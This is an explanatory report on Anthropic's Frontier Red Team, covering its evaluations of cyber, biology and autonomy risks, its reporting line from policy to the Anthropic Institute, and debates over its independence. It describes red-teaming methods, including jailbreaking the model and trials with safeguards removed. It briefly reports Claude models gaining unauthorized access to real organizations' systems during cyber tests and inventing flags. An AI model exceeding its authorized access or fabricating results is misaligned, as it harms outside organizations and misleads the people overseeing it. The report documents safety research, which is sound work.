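# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: why it was placed under policy, and whose questions it answers

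## What the Frontier Red Team is and what it tests

The Frontier Red Team is a research group at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. It tests how the company's newest ("frontier") models could help someone who wanted to cause harm, and what the models could do on their own with little supervision. Through 2025 the team worked mainly on cyber attacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Anthropic expects it to tell the public what it finds. Logan Graham, a machine learning researcher who had advised the British prime minister, helped found the team in 2022 and leads it. The team belonged to Anthropic's policy organization until March 2026, when Anthropic moved it into the Anthropic Institute, a new unit under co-founder Jack Clark.

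Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Anthropic also called it "adversarial testing" in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). In computer security, a red team tries to break into its own employer's systems so that the company can fix the weak points before a real intruder finds them.

Graham told Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, that a security red team protects an organization from outside attackers. His own team exists to protect society from the organization's products, by finding out what a model can do before the ability becomes dangerous. A security tester who finds a hole in a server can hand it to an engineer to fix. When Graham's researchers find that a model is good at breaking into software, there may be nothing to fix, because the same skill makes the model useful to the people who defend that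 software. Most of the people at risk are also outside the company, and they won't know about the finding unless someone tells them. Graham also wants forecasts of what a model will be able to do next year that it can't do today.

### Graham and his staff

Graham studied economics in Canada, then went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and wrote a doctorate on machine learning and causality. From July 2020 to July 2022 he worked at 10 Downing Street as the prime minister's lead adviser on AI. In a December 2025 CV on file with the US Congress, Graham says he wrote the UK's National AI Strategy. He pitched the idea of the team to Anthropic and, according to the CV, became its head in November 2022. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) still named him as its leader in July 2026.

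The team has stayed small. It had 11 people when the Wall Street Journal profiled it in December 2024, and Goldman counted about 15 researchers in September 2025. Graham gave the same figure in December 2025 but added "dozens of external contractors", so more people work on the tests than the staff count includes. There is no later count for the team alone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, the Anthropic Institute began with around 30 people from three research groups. If the Frontier Red Team's size had not changed, it would make up about half of the institute.

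Goldman found that the team included a bioengineering expert, three physicists, and Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Newton Cheng leads the work on cyber misuse, according to *Newton Cheng*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Graham said he most wants team members to have "craftiness", which helps in getting a model to reveal an ability it does not readily display. He also said that people who choose the team are probably more "AGI-pilled" than most, meaning convinced that AI models will keep getting better.

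In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, written in February to recruit colleagues, Heaton (2025) described small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each began with threat modeling, which means working out how a model could cause catastrophic harm in that field and what abilities it would need. The researchers then designed tests for those abilities, ran them at scale, and tried to predict when models would gain the abilities they lacked. They also built safe demonstrations for experts and officials.

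### Evaluations, uplift and safety levels

An evaluation, or "eval", is a test of what a model can do, with set tasks and a way to score them. The team runs thousands of evals. Some resemble an exam, with questions that have right answers. In others, the team puts the model in a simulated environment and records how far it gets, or gives the model to people and measures how well they perform with its help.

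That last kind measures uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance at a task compared with the other tools they could use. The comparison matters because much dangerous information is already public. A model that repeats what a search engine would find provides little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, is Anthropic's own set of rules linking a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it must have. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the leader of another of the company's safety teams called the rules voluntary commitments for mitigating catastrophic risks. The policy groups safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, with the model Claude Opus 4. It tightened security to make it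 harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also blocked a narrow class of answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic can move a model up to ASL-3 without proof that it is dangerous, if tests can't confidently rule the danger out. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that Anthropic acted as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. Goldman made a stronger claim, writing that the designation means the model significantly enhances a user's ability to obtain such weapons.

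The RSP has also changed since then. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* listed complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that the third version of the RSP abandons the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Descriptions of the RSP from 2024 and 2025 assume a stronger promise than the one now in force.

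### A cyber exercise

The team's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, contests that security people use for training. The organizers hide a secret code, the "flag", in a deliberately flawed program or website, and a player proves they broke in by submitting it. Scoring is easy because a flag is either right or wrong. Lucas told a hackers' convention in 2025 that Claude sometimes made up flags.

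In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a public set of high school competition challenges to solving nearly all of them. Solutions to public challenges may be in a model's training data, so the team also wrote its own challenges to check that the improvement was real. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about five percent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier.

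A contest puzzle usually has its flaw in one place, but a real intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network, get into one machine and work outward from there. To test whether a model could do this, the team worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 computers. The model had to survey the network, find and exploit flaws in its software, and spread from machine to machine.

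Without added tools, the models failed. The researchers then gave them Incalmo, a set of software tools that let a model direct the attack with simple instructions. With Incalmo, Claude and other companies' models reproduced an attack similar to a known large-scale theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

If the team had stopped after the first half of the experiment, the result would have been reassuring but misleading, because a capable attacker would also use tools. Much of the skill in evaluation lies in giving the model good tools, and Heaton listed building software frameworks "to squeeze the best possible performance from models" as one of the team's jobs. Any failed test shows only that the model failed with the tools it had, and better tools might change the result. Anthropic expected that later models would plan well enough to make some of Incalmo's help unnecessary.

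These numbers date from March 2025 and are useful now as an illustration of method, since a year later Anthropic was describing its models as able to discover severe vulnerabilities. More capable models also make the tests harder to run safely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Goldman quoted in 2025, doubted that anyone had a method of "safely and effectively testing" such systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during cyber tests.

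### A biology test

In biology, the team has used both exams and experiments with people. One exam, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them, even though each expert answered questions within their own specialty. The experiments with people, called uplift trials, test whether Claude's knowledge would help someone who lacked it, which an exam score doesn't show.

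Anthropic described several such trials in September 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric and looked for critical failures.

The control group uses the internet because that is a would-be attacker's easiest alternative, so any difference between the groups is an estimate of what Claude adds. The researchers removed the safeguards to find out the most the model could contribute. If the model refused to answer, the trial would test its refusals, which a determined person might get around.

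Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures. The results of an earlier, smaller study were less clear. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest model at the time gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan from a participant with access to the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

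The later result is weaker evidence about real attacks the further a written plan is from a weapon. Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker would also need materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers pick up and seldom write down. Skeptics of biological risk from AI rely heavily on tacit knowledge, arguing that better advice will not help a novice much if they cannot do the laboratory work.

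The team had tested this directly in 2024, when it asked eight people to carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many suppose. Eight people doing basic procedures are weak evidence for that conclusion, and when both groups do well, there is little room for a model to show an advantage. In response, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the pandemic prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

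### Autonomy, and the change of focus in 2026

Tests of autonomy are less standardized, since there is no established contest for running a company or improving an AI system. In Project Vend, which Anthropic presented on the team's blog in June 2025, Claude ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Project Fetch, that November, measured how much Claude helped Anthropic staff perform complex tasks with a robot dog. The experiments were not dangerous, but they let the team observe how a model handles a long, open-ended job and how far it can help people act in the physical world.

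This side of the work has grown. Anthropic's 2026 job posting *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* described the year's focus as safety with self-improving, highly autonomous systems, particularly those with "cyber-physical capabilities". The role would focus less on sudden catastrophe and more on risks that build up as models enter ordinary economic and social life. Sample projects included an AI-run business and a study of whether models without safeguards could be used as instruments of control.

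The Frontier Red Team's current page on Anthropic's website lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as the team's subjects. In 2025 the team's blog listed biosecurity instead of national security. Biology may now fall under national security, so the change is poor evidence that the team has stopped its biology tests. The team also does more defensive work than its name suggests. Its recent projects include a service that scans open-source software for vulnerabilities and an effort that used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries.

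Other groups at Anthropic also work on safety. The Safeguards team monitors Anthropic's platforms for misuse and works on Claude's ability to recognize and refuse harmful requests. The Alignment team, which Anthropic has also called Alignment Science, studies whether models remain honest and harmless. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, it is also responsible for shaping Claude's persona. Responsibility for the Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to separate from the Frontier Red Team, because in early 2025 Heaton was hiring engineers to build and run the policy's evaluations, and they were to join his own team.

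## Where the team has reported, 2022 to 2026

There is little evidence of where the Frontier Red Team reported before 2025. By early 2025 it was at least partly in Anthropic's policy organization. Jack Clark remained the most senior person above the team when it moved to the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, because he had led the policy organization and now leads the institute. The evidence after March 2026 is contradictory, because for weeks after announcing the move Anthropic left up job postings that placed the team in "Policy".

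Anthropic has written a good deal about who the Frontier Red Team works with and much less about who manages it. The managers a team reports to can set its priorities, approve its hiring and settle disputes over what it publishes. Colleagues in another department may work with the team every day and have none of those powers.

### Before 2025

The earliest description of the team's place in the company comes from Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an undated document written no earlier than July 2023, since it refers to a blog post from that month. Anthropic named six teams that drove its research on societal, safety and security risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. It added that specialists outside those teams led some of the core work, such as the red teaming of frontier threats, which was led by a "Member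 of Technical Staff (and former UK Government official)" who was launching a new research team.

Anthropic did not name the official, but the description fits Logan Graham, the former Downing Street adviser. The document shows that his work did not belong to Security or Trust & Safety, where an outsider might expect to find a red team, but it does not show where the work did belong. The title "Member of Technical Staff," which AI companies give to researchers and engineers, suggests a technical job, but a company can employ technical staff in a policy department.

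The document is also hard to reconcile with the team's founding date. Goldman and Graham's CV both give 2022, but Anthropic wrote in mid-2023 or later that Graham was still launching the team. Perhaps he began the work alone or nearly alone and hired a proper team the following year. He may also have listed his latest job title for his whole time at Anthropic, as people often do on CVs. Under either explanation, the work would have started in 2022 and the team, as a unit with its own staff, in 2023.

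It is unclear when the team came under policy. By March 2026, Clark had headed public policy at Anthropic for more than five years, according to Field's report for The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, which includes an interview with him. That is nearly as long as the company had existed, so if Graham's group was part of policy from the start, it was also part of Clark's organization from the start.

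### In policy, with ties to research

The first dated statement is from 3 February 2025, when Heaton called his group a "technical research team embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". He was a member of the team and the date is certain, but he was writing on his own website to recruit engineers and researchers, who would want to know that they would be doing real research. "Embedded" is also vague. A team can attend meetings and share projects in two organizations while only one of them approves its budget, and Heaton did not say which one approved his team's.

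His description of the work does explain why the team needed both organizations. The team tested unreleased models and ran large experiments, which it could hardly have done without the research organization. It also worked with what he called "key national security and policy actors", who were the policy organization's contacts.

Goldman's report of 4 September 2025 is the best evidence for any part of the period. Goldman wrote that the team sat in the policy division led by Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams sat under the company's technical leadership. She quoted Clark calling the placement a "very intentional decision", though the rest of that sentence is her paraphrase. She had also interviewed Graham in Las Vegas, and Anthropic supplied the article's photograph of Clark, Graham and Keane Lucas. A company that cooperated so closely is unlikely to have let a basic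 error about its own structure stand.

Goldman did not report whether Graham answered to Clark directly or to someone between them. She also did not mention the research organization, which Heaton had put on an equal footing with policy seven months earlier. Most likely, the team formally belonged to policy all along and Heaton was describing how it worked day to day. Anthropic may have moved it fully into policy during those months, but Goldman reported no move that year, and Clark was talking about a choice he had already made. A formal arrangement with managers on both sides would also fit what Heaton wrote.

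### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced the institute on 11 March 2026, and CIO's *Anthropic announces think tank to examine AI’s effect on economy and society* (2026) covered it the same day. Anthropic was "bringing together and expanding" three of its research teams: the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI in the real world; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy. Clark gave up the public policy job and became Head of Public Benefit, a new title.

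Anthropic also hired Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law. The economist Anton Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change economic activity, and Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI to connect the economics work to the training of models. Anthropic planned further teams, including one on forecasting AI progress. Clark told Field that he expected the institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future. If that happens, the red team will soon be a small part of the institute unless it grows at the same rate.

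Public Policy became a separate team under Sarah Heck, who had been Anthropic's head of external affairs and had earlier worked at the payments company Stripe and on the White House National Security Council. Her team covers subjects on which Anthropic already has a position, including export controls, infrastructure investment, protections for electricity customers, and the transparency of AI models. The institute's stated job is to report what Anthropic learns from building its models and to hear from workers and communities that expect AI to disrupt their lives. Until March, Clark was responsible for both the researchers who measured what the models could do and the staff who argued Anthropic's case to governments, but the two groups have had different heads since then.

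The public policy team was also growing, though press accounts differ on when. Field wrote, citing Anthropic, that the team had tripled in 2025. Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court*, relying on Axios, reported that the company was then tripling it. Anthropic's announcement gave no figure but said the company would open its first Washington office that spring.

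Clark told Field that he changed jobs mainly because of the pace of AI progress. Looking back on 2025, he saw that he had spent more time on policy matters, such as the California AI safety law SB 53, than on AI research and development and other subjects he wanted to follow. Anthropic did not present the split as a way to protect the researchers from the policy staff. The announcement came only days after Anthropic had sued the US government over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but an organization with three outside hires ready on its first day probably took longer than that to plan. Clark told Field that the institute had been in the works for a while and that he had been thinking about such a role since November, about two months after Goldman published his defense of having the red team under policy. Field had the November date only from Clark.

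The red team itself changed less than the new names suggest. Graham still led it, and Clark was still above him. Its closest colleagues in the organization were now economists and social scientists instead of people who deal with governments.

The team also depends on people outside that reporting line for computing power. Clark told Field that, apart from the computing power reserved for the first stage of training frontier models, Anthropic divides its computing week by week according to "what seems most important". The institute therefore has no guaranteed share, though Clark did not expect conflicts over this. The red team needs computing power to run its tests at scale, so whoever makes the weekly decision has some control over its work.

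### Job postings that still named Policy

Anthropic's job postings continued to place the team under Policy after the announcement. A copy of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* from 27 March 2026, 16 days after the institute launched, opened by describing a small technical research team "within Anthropic's Policy organization". The posting for the Emerging Risks role had the same phrase on 6 April, as did *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* on 27 May, eleven weeks after the launch. None of the three mentioned the institute.

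The likeliest explanation is that Anthropic wrote the descriptions before March and nobody updated them. In the cyber posting, Anthropic wrote that "2026 will be the year" in which models reach expert level in several areas of cybersecurity, which sounds like a prediction made around the new year. The three postings also share most of their introductory paragraph, including a sentence on the team's focus for 2026. Someone probably copied it from one posting to the next, in which case the three count as one piece of evidence. If the paragraph was written around the new year, it is decent evidence that the team was still in policy in early 2026, but poor evidence about where it reported later.

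The autonomy posting has newer hiring terms than the other two, with separate lines for education, field of study and years of experience. This counts against that explanation, since someone seems to have worked on the posting in the spring. But a recruiting department can change the standard terms in every posting without asking each team to reread its introduction.

An undated paragraph in a job posting is not enough to outweigh both Anthropic's announcement, in which Clark leads an institute made up of the three teams, and Field's account, which came partly from Clark. If the postings were accurate and the team never left the policy organization, the institute would be a shared name for publications and joint projects, the red team's managers would have stayed where they were, and the team would now answer to Heck, who took over public policy. Even if the team did move, the managers directly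 above the researchers may well have stayed the same, with only the name of the organization changing.

Finally, Anthropic may use "Policy organization" as an umbrella term for both the institute and Heck's team. The cyber posting offers some support. The job was in the Policy organization, but the person hired would work with "Security, Safeguards, Policy, and other partner teams", so the posting used "Policy" for both a large organization and a smaller team inside it.

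That double meaning may well be older than the institute. Before March the policy organization contained both the red team and the staff who dealt with governments, and the researchers would have needed a name for those colleagues. In the announcement, Anthropic called Heck's group both the "Public Policy team" and the "Public Policy organization", and it named nobody as head of a larger body above her and Clark. The missing word "Public" in the job postings doesn't clarify the meaning either, because the press has used the two titles interchangeably. Goldman called Clark head of policy, Field called Clark head of public policy, and Engadget called Heck the new "Head of Policy".

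The umbrella explanation is therefore still possible, but it requires that Anthropic have an organization it has not otherwise described, whereas the first explanation requires only that a web page be out of date. A posting that Anthropic wrote from scratch after 11 March would help decide between them.

### What the website and the share filing add

Anthropic's website lists the Frontier Red Team among its research teams, but the list groups research by subject and can't show whether the team answers to the research organization. A copy of the *Research* page from November 2025, less than three months after Goldman had placed the team in policy, lists it beside Interpretability, Alignment and Societal Impacts. By 25 July 2026 Anthropic had added Economic Research to the list, but it still had no heading for the institute.

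The team's own page doesn't show where it reports either. A copy from 24 November 2026 has the heading "Bridging research and policy" above a sentence about turning technical findings into evidence that officials and companies can use. That sentence is close to Heaton's February 2025 description of the team, but it covers what the researchers do and leaves out their place in the company.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. A company must identify its executive officers in an S-1 but need not name the manager of each research group, so the filing is more useful for establishing Clark's rank than Graham's. The two executives on the cover are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei.

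| Date | Source | Where it places the team | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 or later | Anthropic, note on risk research | Outside six named teams, with no organization given | Official, but undated and without Graham's name |
| 3 February 2025 | Heaton | In both policy and research | First-hand, but informal and unclear about managers |
| 4 September 2025 | Goldman | In policy, under Clark | Strong, with Clark on the record |
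| 11 March 2026 | Anthropic, launch announcement | In the Anthropic Institute, under Clark | Strong, from the company itself |
| 27 March to 27 May 2026 | Anthropic, cyber job posting, and two others | In the Policy organization | Official, but probably written before the move |
| 24 November 2026 | Anthropic, team page | No organization given | Official, but no help on managers |

### What remains unknown

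The largest gap in the record is from 2022 to 2024. Clark describes the placement as intentional, which fits equally well with a team that he took into policy at its founding and one that started among the researchers and moved to him later. The second history would mean that someone at Anthropic had tried the more usual arrangement and given it up.

It is also unclear how many managers there are between Graham and Clark, and whom Clark reports to. Clark told Field that he had talked with Dario Amodei about transparency the week before the interview, but co-founders can talk without one managing the other. Heaton's "both" might imply that the research organization still has some formal say over the team, but this is not certain.

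In early 2025 Heaton was hiring engineers to run the tests for the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it is also unclear where they report now. Anthropic did not mention them when it announced the institute, so they may have moved with the rest of the team or gone to a group closer to the decisions on releasing models.

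## Why Anthropic put the team under policy

Anthropic says it put the Frontier Red Team under policy so that the team's findings would reach people outside the company as well as its own executives. The fullest account is the one Jack Clark gave Goldman in 2025. In the quotes Goldman published, Clark and Logan Graham explained why Anthropic has a team that publishes, but not why such a team couldn't do the same work from the research organization. Most of the other arguments for and against the placement are inferences from how the team works.

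### What Clark and Graham have said

When Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision", he also said the team produces evidence to guide both company decisions and public debate. Only the public debate is a reason to put the team with policy staff, because a research or security team could supply evidence for a release decision just as well and might be closer to the model. Clark also hoped that publishing the findings would draw other people into working on the same risks. He expected this to create a far larger market for AI, though he said safety was the main purpose.

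Graham described the mandate as finding risks as fast as possible and telling the world about them. As far as he knew, no other team had that explicit task. His staff needed some time to work out which information was too sensitive to share and who was responsible for dealing with it. Goldman connected the mandate to the team's placement under policy, but she didn't quote Clark or Graham making that connection. Anthropic may have chosen policy because it wanted the team to publish, or Clark may have taken on the team first and given it a public role afterwards.

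Goldman found that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research. OpenAI's red teaming fed into its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind ran its own safety evaluations. She didn't say which executives were in charge, and either company may have reorganized since September 2025.

Clark was already using red teaming in policy work in early 2023. When someone on an online forum asked what Anthropic's policy team did, Clark answered in a comment that a colleague posted for him. He wrote that red teaming was a great idea to push to policymakers because it was "shovel ready" for existing systems and might still help with much larger ones. Whenever he demonstrated Claude, he also broke it to illustrate the safety problems. He got Claude to play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne in a demonstration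 for the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of US lawmakers.

As head of policy, Clark was therefore using adversarial tests to teach officials months before Anthropic announced its research on national security threats. He credited Anthropic's earlier red-teaming research to the Societal Impacts team and said his staff had helped with the paper and some of the work. Putting researchers who could produce such evidence in his organization would have been a small extension of this work, though Clark has not described the decision that way.

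### The 2023 biology study

In July 2023 Anthropic described the pilot project for what it called "frontier threats red teaming", which studied whether its model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. Five days earlier, the company had joined commitments at the White House that included testing AI systems for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks.

Specialists with decades of experience first define the threat by specifying what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and how frequent the model's correct answers would have to be. Causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of a threat. The specialists then spend 100 hours or more working with the model. Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on later models.

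In the biology study, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. The experts learned to converse with the model and to "jailbreak" it, or get around its training to refuse. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that were active on the public product.

The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though this was infrequent in most of the areas studied. Larger models appeared more capable, and Anthropic thought that access to tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than they could with the internet alone, and do things they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic said these effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, and worried that the danger could become real within two to three years.

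Anthropic also found ways to reduce the risk. Simple changes in training helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Filters built on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, made it harder to collect the chain of expert information an attacker would need. Anthropic had added these measures to its public model by the time it published.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive and gave no scores. The comparison with the internet seems to have been a judgment, because Anthropic said it still wanted to run experiments measuring the speedup against a search engine. The team's later trials with control groups made that kind of comparison. The forecast of two to three years held up fairly well. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards 22 months later, though only as a precaution.

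The study also explains why the team needed people who knew governments. Anthropic wrote that national security communities already had a lot of relevant expertise and that governments were familiar with the field. The company was briefing governments and other AI laboratories on details it would not publish, and setting up a process for laboratories to report such risks to one another and to other relevant parties. A policy department is used to dealing with officials and deciding who may see sensitive information.

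That last step is an inference, because Anthropic never mentioned its policy organization in the post. It said it was building a research team and advertised for technical researchers who could prototype quickly. It also wanted new, impartial third parties to conduct national security evaluations, so it didn't treat its own testing as enough. According to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, from October 2023 or later, the company had contracted a third party to test its model for misuse relevant to national security.

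### Arguments for the placement

Jen Weedon, a Columbia University lecturer who researches best practices in AI red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's position in the org chart shapes its incentives. She said that by putting the team under policy, Anthropic was communicating that catastrophic risks are political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought this probably gave the company leverage in Washington.

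Weedon was giving an expert's judgment about incentives, and Goldman quoted no example from her of the placement changing a finding. Her point also applies to any other department the team could join. Managers who have to launch a product would want a red team to finish quickly and find little. A security department would probably steer it towards intruders and stolen data. The case for placing the team under policy therefore depends on whether the pressures there are easier to live with than those elsewhere.

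Anthropic's own argument is that putting the team under policy helps it publish. A manager whose job is to inform officials and the public has a reason to get findings out, while alarming findings create problems for a manager who has to ship a model. But a team can publish without being under policy. Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which is outside policy, has its own blog, according to an Anthropic job posting. Being under policy might give the red team practice in explaining things to people who don't read research papers. Dan Lahav, whose company tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, told Goldman that the red team's members have to be "hardcore AI scientists" who can also communicate their results clearly.

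Clark kept making the argument about publishing after the team moved from the policy organization to the Anthropic Institute. In June 2026, he said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that technology companies had typically told only optimistic stories about their products, and that social media had shown this doesn't work, according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He wanted the institute to tell the whole story, including on cyber risks.

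Anthropic moved the red team with Clark instead of leaving it beside the public policy group that Sarah Heck took over. This suggests that the public mission was a bigger reason for the earlier placement than daily contact with government relations staff, though Clark may also have wanted to keep researchers he already managed.

Anthropic has said it needs outside experts, but it hasn't said that it put the team under policy to reach them. The need is greatest where governments hold the knowledge. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) recommends that governments fund independent testing bodies, because much of the expertise on national security risks will be inside government agencies. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since a company can't get classified knowledge just by hiring people.

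Clark's policy team had worked on those relationships early. In his 2023 comment, Clark wrote that the team tried to meet every request from policymakers, no matter how junior the person or how small the country. He expected officials to later give more weight to advice from companies that had helped them before it was strategic. A red team inside the same organization could share those contacts.

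The argument is weaker for the team's other subjects. University researchers helped build the simulated networks for its cyber tests, and the team can enter Claude in hacking contests without government contacts. Biosecurity experts work in nonprofits and universities as well as in government. A research team with good outside contacts could do most of this work.

Placing the team under policy also separates it from the people who train the models. Neither Clark nor Graham gave Goldman this reason, but it may be the best one. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the people who evaluate a model are often the people who developed it, and that their strong incentives to release it quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down or ignore worrying results. Developers who have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate have a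 similar incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause would be extremely costly.

Under policy, the red team's managers had no training schedule to meet. But a separate team inside research could have had the same benefit, and Anthropic left its other safety teams under technical leadership. If it had thought separation essential, it would presumably have moved more of them. The red team's staff also still work for a company that earns its money from the models they test.

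### Arguments against it

A team outside the research organization may hear about a new model late and have little say in what happens to it. In the 2023 study, the red team could find dangerous knowledge, but it couldn't fix the problem alone. The remedies were changes in training and filters on the model's answers, which need the cooperation of the people who train and deploy the model.

In practice the distance seems to have been small, if Heaton was right that the team was embedded in both organizations. Anthropic named the Frontier Red Team as a frequent collaborator in its Alignment Science job posting, alongside the teams for interpretability and fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adjusts a model's behavior. Anthropic also promised, in its 2026 posting for a cyber researcher, work that would "inform decisions at the highest levels of the company". Job postings may exaggerate,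 but the claim fits the team's part in the decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness is whether it will put national security concerns raised by its policy team ahead of its business interests, and that nobody could know the answer yet. In Lin's description, the policy team raises a concern and someone else decides. A red team under the head of research would face the same difficulty, but its manager might be present when the company plans the next training run.

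A more serious worry is that the policy staff have proposals to promote, and an executive who oversees both the tests and the proposals may favor tests that help make the case, even if he never asks anyone to change a result. In 2023 Clark listed proposals his team was pushing, including better measurement of AI systems through the US standards agency, NIST. He wrote at the time that his team aimed to give impartial advice, including points unfavorable to Anthropic, such as the serious safety problems of large models. This was an early answer to the worry, but a warning about large models also supports the measures his team was proposing.

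Clark gave Goldman an example of how closely the two kinds of work were connected. Anthropic had told the White House in official submissions that it expected very powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark said this prediction came directly from the kinds of new tests the red team was running, on which scores kept rising. He trusted the scores because Anthropic had never published the tests, so no model could have learned the answers beforehand. That is a good reason to keep a test secret, but it also meant officials who read the prediction couldn't examine the evidence behind it.

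Anthropic removed part of this problem in March 2026 by putting someone else in charge of public policy, but Graham is still an advocate as well as a tester. Revell reported in July 2026 that Graham was calling for industry-wide safety standards and warning that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves. A researcher may reasonably draw conclusions from his own results and state them publicly, but officials then have to read his next results knowing what he wants them to do.

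Placing the team under policy may also favor findings that are easy to demonstrate. A video of a model breaking into a network is easier to show a lawmaker than a table in which two groups scored about the same. Anthropic asked its cyber researchers to turn technical findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public, and preferred candidates who had built demonstrations before. Clark's question about rabies was a similar demonstration. It showed lawmakers that Claude's safeguards were loose, but not whether the answer would have helped anyone.

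Some of the team's published work counts against this worry. The team reported its small 2024 laboratory trial, which found no benefit from Claude, and in 2025 Keane Lucas told a hacking convention about Claude's failures as well as its wins. But Anthropic chose to publish these results. A preference for striking findings would have most of its effect earlier, when the team decides which experiments to run, and outsiders see very little of that.

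### Whether a policy home counts as independence

Corporate governance has a stricter kind of independence than separation from the people who train models. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. Under the three lines model, which is common in banking and among listed companies, the people who build and sell a product also manage its risks. Specialists such as risk managers and lawyers support them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether all of this works and report directly to the board of directors. Unlike the builders and specialists, the auditors are outside management, because part-time board members would otherwise depend on what the executives choose to tell them.

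By this standard, the Frontier Red Team was not independent under policy and is not independent now. Clark is part of management, and neither Goldman nor Anthropic, in announcing the institute, mentioned a reporting line from Graham to the board. Moving the team to research or security would not have made it independent.

The team's work most resembles that of the specialists who support and challenge the builders. Schuett considered whether companies should give that role to their existing technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, and advised that they "arguably" should not, noting that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. That warning fits Graham's researchers, whose whole job is testing for risk, less well than the managers above them, since a head of policy also handles laws and government relations, as Clark did in 2025.

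Schuett also described a red team that would serve the auditors, who could bring it in before or after a release to check whether everyone else had missed something. He gave the example of OpenAI, which asked outside experts to look for ways to misuse its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it. Graham's researchers have the skills for such an assignment, but it would be independent in Schuett's sense only if the auditors commissioned the work and took the results to the board.

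Even then, somebody would have to check the team's own tests. In Schuett's article on internal audit, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. The red team's results belong with the risk officer's report. An auditor would check, for example, whether the researchers gave a model good enough tools before they concluded that it couldn't attack a network. Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or the three lines model, but his information dated from 2024 or earlier, and he allowed that companies might have such structures without announcing them. On that evidence, the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were no more independent than Anthropic's, although they sat closer to research.

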